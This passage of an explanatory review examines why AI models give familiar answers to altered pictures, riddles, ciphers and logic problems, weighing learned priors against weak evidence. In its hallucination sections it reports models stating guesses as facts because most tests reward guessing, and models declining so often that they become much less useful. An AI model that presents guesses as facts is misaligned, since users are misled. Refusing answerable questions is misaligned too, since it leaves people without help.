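In a second test from the same experiment, the model had to distinguish four plain rectangles from five, where there is no usual number to expect. The probe was right 99% of the time and the full model 66%. The model therefore loses visual information while producing its answer, even when no familiar fact conflicts with the image.

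Alzahrani and colleagues found further signs that models underuse their evidence. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the answer. In the two models they examined, the parts to be counted received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Directly increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. The change adds no information, so the models must already have had the evidence behind these gains. But the gains were small, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model.

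Other experiments made the familiar subject harder to recognize. Vo and colleagues raised accuracy from 17% to 38% by removing the background. In CounterCount, blurring everything except the parts to be counted improved accuracy by 4.3 points, but replacing a word such as "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference. The models' expectations therefore seem to come from recognizing the subject in the picture.

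Some of the visual evidence is weak. Models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the images when a part was removed, but for only about a quarter to a third when one was added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. An ideal observer might show the same asymmetry in ordinary photographs, because a missing leg could be hidden behind another, while an extra leg is harder to explain.

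Alzahrani and colleagues found that letting four models reason before answering improved their accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points. In tests by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. Long reasoning may not have caused the decline, since models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest. Any error that more reasoning fixes fails the ideal-observer test, because an ideal observer has unlimited computation and would not make that error.

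### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples help more than any of these instructions. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered pictures, such as a three-legged peacock. Each prompt first showed up to 32 pictures of other subjects with the correct answers, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5". With 16 examples, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 27.2 percentage points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter version.

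The examples seem to make models use an ability they already have. When Wang and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes in a picture, examples didn't reliably help, and for some numbers they made the answers worse. The examples also helped less with four- and five-legged animals than with animals that had fewer legs.

The improvement could come from a corrected prior or from giving the evidence more weight. Where possible, about half the examples showed altered pictures, so an ideal observer would learn from them that such pictures were common in the test. Wang and colleagues also found that the examples shifted the models' attention away from signs of the animal's identity and toward its visible legs. This shift fits with giving the evidence more weight, but a weaker prior could also produce it.

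Another of their experiments used no examples and instead blocked the parts of a model's image data that identified the subject, such as those corresponding to "peacock". Gemma-4 31B's leg-counting accuracy across normal and altered pictures together rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less. The model had no indication that altered pictures were common, so the remaining image data must often have been good enough to give the right count.

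The experiments therefore suggest that the models err mainly by giving too little weight to good visual evidence, though weak counting adds errors, especially for larger numbers. The prior determines which wrong answer the models give. The remedies work better for some models than others. Vo and colleagues found that worked examples didn't help OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes doubted that the examples' answers were correct.

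### What the remedies cost on normal pictures

The warning in CounterCount removed a few errors and had little effect on normal images, so those errors were not a necessary result of having a prior. Blurring the image and redirecting attention are harder to judge as remedies, because someone first has to mark the parts the model should count.

Worked examples lowered accuracy more in some tasks than in others. The table shows how 16 examples changed the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model, in percentage points.

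| Task | Altered pictures | Normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position relative to another object | +12.3 | +2.9 |

In four of the five tasks, the model got better at altered pictures without getting worse at normal ones, so its errors on the altered pictures were not a necessary consequence of having a prior either.

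Counting legs looks more like a trade-off. With these figures, the examples raise total accuracy only if more than about 18% of the pictures are altered. The threshold is almost the same for the 32-billion-parameter model, which gained 32.6 points and lost 7.0. Five-legged animals are far rarer than that in everyday use, so adding such examples to every prompt would probably make leg counting less accurate overall.

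But these errors reflect how badly the models count. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not fall this way on normal images, because models could rely on their priors about the subject. For a model that counts this poorly, the prior that spiders have eight legs is more reliable than counting the legs. A model that relies less on its priors will make more mistakes until its counting improves.

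People count correctly in both normal and altered images almost every time, so a better counter would not face this trade-off. Training can also reduce the models' errors. Vo and colleagues found that models trained specifically to count, some of them quite small, averaged 36% on the altered images, about twice the score of the five leading models. The models that Wang and colleagues tested do face a trade-off in leg counting, but it isn't inevitable when the picture is clear.

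### Easy questions with no usual answer

The altered pictures were designed to contradict expectations, so they can't show how often expectations cause errors on simple visual questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader sample of 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four close variants by a team mostly from Google DeepMind. One requires counting the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

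The original question in each group had to be one that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail easy questions in general.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they could solve every group. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on every try, their average score was 85.8%. Independent errors would produce much of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would have only an 89% chance of giving four right answers in a row.

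Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. The errors included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols. This suggests that the visual evidence was weak, since reasoning can't recover information the model failed to extract from the image.

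Few of these visual errors seem to be caused by a prior. To attribute an error to a prior, we have to identify the answer that past experience makes likely and show that the model gave it. Past experience gives us no reason to expect a particular number of mugs without steam, or a particular colour for the third letter of a word on a sign.

The models' inconsistent answers also count against an explanation from priors alone. An ideal observer always chooses the most probable answer, so unless there is a tie, it gives the same answer every time it sees the same question. If a model usually answers a question correctly but sometimes gets it wrong, it can evidently reach the right answer with the prior and evidence it has. The occasional error must come from randomness in how the model produces answers, although a prior may influence which wrong answer it gives.

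Priors are a more plausible cause of errors on some of the other questions in Humanity's First Exam. In 13 of its 136 groups, the model has to follow instructions that go against its natural output. Language models show a similar pattern when a familiar text question has an unfamiliar answer. But those 13 groups contain only text, and most of the exam's wrong answers involve images. Expectation therefore probably explains only a minority of the exam's errors, though it can explain about two thirds of those on CounterCount's altered images.

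## When language models answer the familiar question instead of the one asked

A language model receives the exact words of a written question. A model can lose a dog's fifth leg while processing an image, but any current model can read the word "four" in a riddle about four fish. When a model gives the usual answer to an unusual written question, weak evidence is therefore a less likely explanation than it is for images.

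### Likely words come more easily

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this training should leave traces even in tasks that have nothing to do with prediction. A model looks for the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output that maximizes

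P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is a prior, which is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it computed the two factors separately.

Simple ciphers are a good test because each message has exactly one correct decoding. The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". For a perfect decoder, P(input | output) is zero for every sentence but the right one, so the prior makes no difference. An imperfect decoder leaves some probability on wrong sentences. Suppose its decoding favours the correct but rare word over a similar common one by 20 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as probable in that place. The posterior then favours the common word by 5 to 1, and the model writes the wrong word.

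McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could decode sentences in a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. It also did worse on rare tasks. A shift of 12 letters is over 100 times rarer online than a shift of 13, and with that shift GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

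Those scores are now out of date, as are the ones from a follow-up a year later. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of probability but not removed it. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), but it needed far more reasoning for the second letters.

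An ideal observer would decode every sentence correctly, so having a good prior does not make these errors unavoidable. A model that decodes badly should rely on what sentences usually look like, just as a model that counts badly should assume that a spider has eight legs. But better decoding would remove the errors without making anything else worse. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run code, which shifts letters equally well whatever the message.

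### Riddles without the trick

More recent tests use famous puzzles, altered so that the usual answer is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often because they confidently repeated the original solution.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles by changing a few words. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the only explanation needed is that three days passed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the 30 original riddles and 30 altered versions ten times each, and a hundred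 people answered six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from treating a straightforward question as a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake and took a real riddle literally.

Fascendini and colleagues discuss the objection that the models are rational to expect a trick, because almost every question that sounds like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular question needs one. The expectation is sound, but an ideal observer would overrule it here because the word "Monday" is strong enough evidence against it.

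The results also show that a model can be good at riddles without doing badly on questions that merely sound like them. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over the whole test. Half of the questions were altered, so it must have scored at least about 82% on those, even if it got every original right.

None of the models used extended reasoning in this experiment, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the scores measure quick answers. More reasoning might fix many of the errors, as it did for text questions on Humanity's First Exam.

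Reasoning can also entrench an expectation. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models interactive versions of the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. It examined 293 failed attempts by three recent models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. More than four fifths of the reasoning built on a wrong belief from the first few steps. Even when a model worked out the correct solution, it usually went back to its first belief. Models often justified this with an assumption about how such puzzles usually work, although nothing on the screen supported it. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often reasoning corrects a first impression. But an ideal observer would never discard a correct solution it had already found, so a sound prior can't excuse these errors.

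### One riddle, two kinds of user

Another riddle in the test by Fascendini and colleagues is about two fathers and two sons who catch three fish and have one each. The three people are a grandfather, his son and his grandson. The altered version has four fish, and the simple answer is that four people went fishing. A model that still answers "grandfather, father and son" accounts for only three of the four fish.

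In everyday use, though, a user who writes "four" may have changed the riddle on purpose or may have misremembered it and want the classic solution, and the prompt doesn't show which. Suppose that for every person who deliberately asks about four fish, 1,000 people mean to ask the classic riddle, and 1% of them write "four" by mistake. Then ten of the eleven people who write "four" want the familiar answer. The better answer depends on how often people make this mistake.

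| Where the question comes from | Chance that the user wants the classic answer |
|---|---|
| Everyday users, 1% of whom misremember the number | 91% |
| Everyday users, 0.1% of whom misremember it | 50% |
| A test made of altered riddles | 0% |

In the first case, the prior is useful because a model that always took the wording literally would disappoint far more users than it satisfied.

The prior should matter less when more of the wording has changed. In another riddle, a driver with broken headlights avoids a black dog in a town painted black, with no working street lights. The solution is that it was daytime. The altered version says it was night and all the street lights were working. If each change has a 1% chance of being a slip, and the slips are independent, only one in 10,000 people who mean to ask the classic riddle would make both. With the same 1,000 to 1 ratio as before, the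 chance that the user wants the classic answer falls to about 9%. Answering "It was daytime" is then a mistake, and also contradicts the question.

In an ordinary conversation, a model can address both interpretations. It can say that four people went fishing, and add that in the classic version, with three fish, they are a grandfather, father and son. This serves both kinds of user and takes only one extra sentence. The experiment ruled out this reply by requiring "one definitive answer". A model faces a trade-off only when it has to act on a single interpretation and can't ask which one the user meant.

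### Believable conclusions

Logic problems remove the uncertainty about what the user meant, because the only task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, the argument "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, therefore penguins can fly" is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. But people are more likely to reject a valid argument if its conclusion is unbelievable, and to accept an invalid one if its conclusion sounds right. The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard described this *belief bias* in 1983.

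Language models also show belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did better when logic agreed with intuition. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), which introduces a set of Japanese problems with valid but unbelievable conclusions, reviews earlier studies with similar results. It also suggests that developers may reinforce the bias when they train models on human preferences.

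Belief bias can be a sensible shortcut for someone whose logic is unreliable. Suppose half of the arguments a person hears are valid, and that the conclusion is unbelievable in 10% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones. An unbelievable conclusion then favours "invalid" by 5 to 1. If the person checks the logic and judges the argument valid, and such checks are right 80% of the time, the check favours "valid" by only 4 to 1, so the person should lean slightly toward "invalid". If the checks are right 99% of the time, the argument is about 95% likely to be valid, and the person should accept it as valid despite its unbelievable conclusion.

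The bias reduces errors only while the reasoning is weak. An ideal observer would check the logic perfectly and wouldn't need the bias. People and models share it, but that doesn't show that it's unavoidable, because both may just be imperfect at logic.

Sometimes even perfect reasoning doesn't settle the answer. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (September 2026), Arthur tested people and models on abductive reasoning, or choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one of the 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." Participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had started ringing during a performance, and the expected answer is the phone.

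The 120 participants were right 78.8% of the time. They scored 82.5% on problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong. The pattern held across the eight models in the study, all older models with public weights. The seven reasoning models also tended to use longer reasoning on problems that took people longer, even after Arthur adjusted for text length.

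With two options, people would score about 47.8% by guessing, so this result suggests a shared illusion less strongly than it may seem to. If a common expectation had led people and R1 to the same wrong answer, people should have scored well below 50%. They may have done so on some of the problems, but on average they were split. The figures also imply that R1 failed only about 17 of the 160 problems, a small sample.

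An even split may also mean that some problems have no clear answer. Other people had written the explanations and decided which was correct, and an earlier language model had filtered the pairs to keep those that were hardest to tell apart. If a story doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, even an ideal observer will get some of these problems wrong. Errors on them are therefore more likely to be unavoidable than errors on the riddles, where the answer follows from the words.

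### Why training produces false facts

Models also make up facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They argue that errors like this begin in *pretraining*, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people not yet seen. A model that imitates the source faithfully will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people absent from its training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only guess these,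 and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about facts with no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false answers is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model and its training text give answers that the model rates as reasonably probable. With s = 20%, 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates, the minimum is 18% minus δ. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, so a model that imitates its training text well makes false statements even if the text contains none.

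A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it imitates the text badly, so its δ is large. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every model must make things up. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. They describe a program that avoids these errors by looking up answers in a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise saying that it doesn't know.

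*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts anything outside the source of the training text as a hallucination, even if it is true, so a new and correct scientific discovery would count as one. This makes little difference for birthdays, since nearly all guesses are wrong, but it limits what we can conclude about reasoning from the earlier theory.

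After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues think false answers survive this stage because most tests reward guessing. They found that nine of ten popular tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer would lose one point, so the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points.

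The two scoring rules change the loss but not the model's posterior. An ideal observer would guess under the first and decline to answer under the second. Its prior determines its best guess at the date, but whether it should state that guess depends on how much harm a false answer does.

### How often current models guess

If false answers were an unavoidable result of learning from text, leading models should all give them at similar rates. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and admissions that the model doesn't know.

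In autumn 2026, the rates differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, before updating its questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even though that model tied for first place in the firm's overall index of ability. So a highly capable model can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer.

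A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model can easily avoid false answers by hardly answering at all, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy.

The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From this score and the other figures, we can work out how two of the best models handled the questions.

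| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good; otherwise Carbon is. The difference partly reflects how much each model knows and partly how willing it is to guess.

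*KGHaluBench* (2026) separates the two more clearly by comparing older, smaller models with equal knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were each correct on 38.8% of the subjects in the test. But Llama declined to answer much more often, so it was wrong on only 30% of them, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Declining too often makes a model much less useful, though, and three other models, including GPT-5 Mini, declined about half of the questions or more.

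Developers can also reduce guessing quickly. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose by 4 percentage points at the same time. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* describes a drop of 38 points between two earlier Gemini models. A newer model may know more, so rising accuracy doesn't prove that guessing less loses no correct answers. Declining to answer 100 questions, each with a 30% chance of success, avoids about 70 false answers but also loses about 30 correct ones.

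These differences are strong evidence against the idea that a high rate of false answers is necessary. Every model will lack some facts because no training text contains them all, and even an ideal observer with the same text would lack them. But a model doesn't have to present a guess as a fact. A more cautious model will miss a few answers it would have guessed correctly, and developers can weigh that loss against the harm of false answers.

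Scoring has started to change as well. Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same criticism of ordinary tests as Kalai and colleagues. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives 10% of its weight to factual accuracy and 5% to avoiding false answers. The incentive is modest, but a model that tries to improve its ranking by guessing at every fact is now penalized somewhat for its mistakes.

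### Memorization and expectation

Memorization is a simpler explanation for the riddle errors, and Fascendini and colleagues found good evidence for it. They gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

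But a memorized riddle can act as a prior. It biases the model toward a particular answer before it has processed the rest of the question, though this prior is much narrower than "slow motion is common" or "dogs have four legs". A model that only recited from memory would ignore the altered words, and these models did not. They looked for a trick in 83% of the original riddles and 50% of the altered ones, so the new wording had some influence, though not enough.

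Memorization also can't explain all the errors in text. Nobody had published the sentence about dogs climbing a jungle before McCoy and colleagues made it up, yet models decoded such sentences more accurately when they were more probable. Belief bias depends on general knowledge, such as facts about penguins. Arthur argues that models would have answered nearly all the abductive problems correctly if they had memorized them, although he can't rule out that some of the problems were in the training data.

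The objection does show that not every expectation learned from data is a good prior. A learner that has read the same riddle a thousand times has strong evidence about how that riddle ends, but much weaker evidence about a version with a different number. If it is almost as certain about the altered version as about the original, it has generalized badly. A better reasoner could remember the original equally well and still notice that the number had changed.
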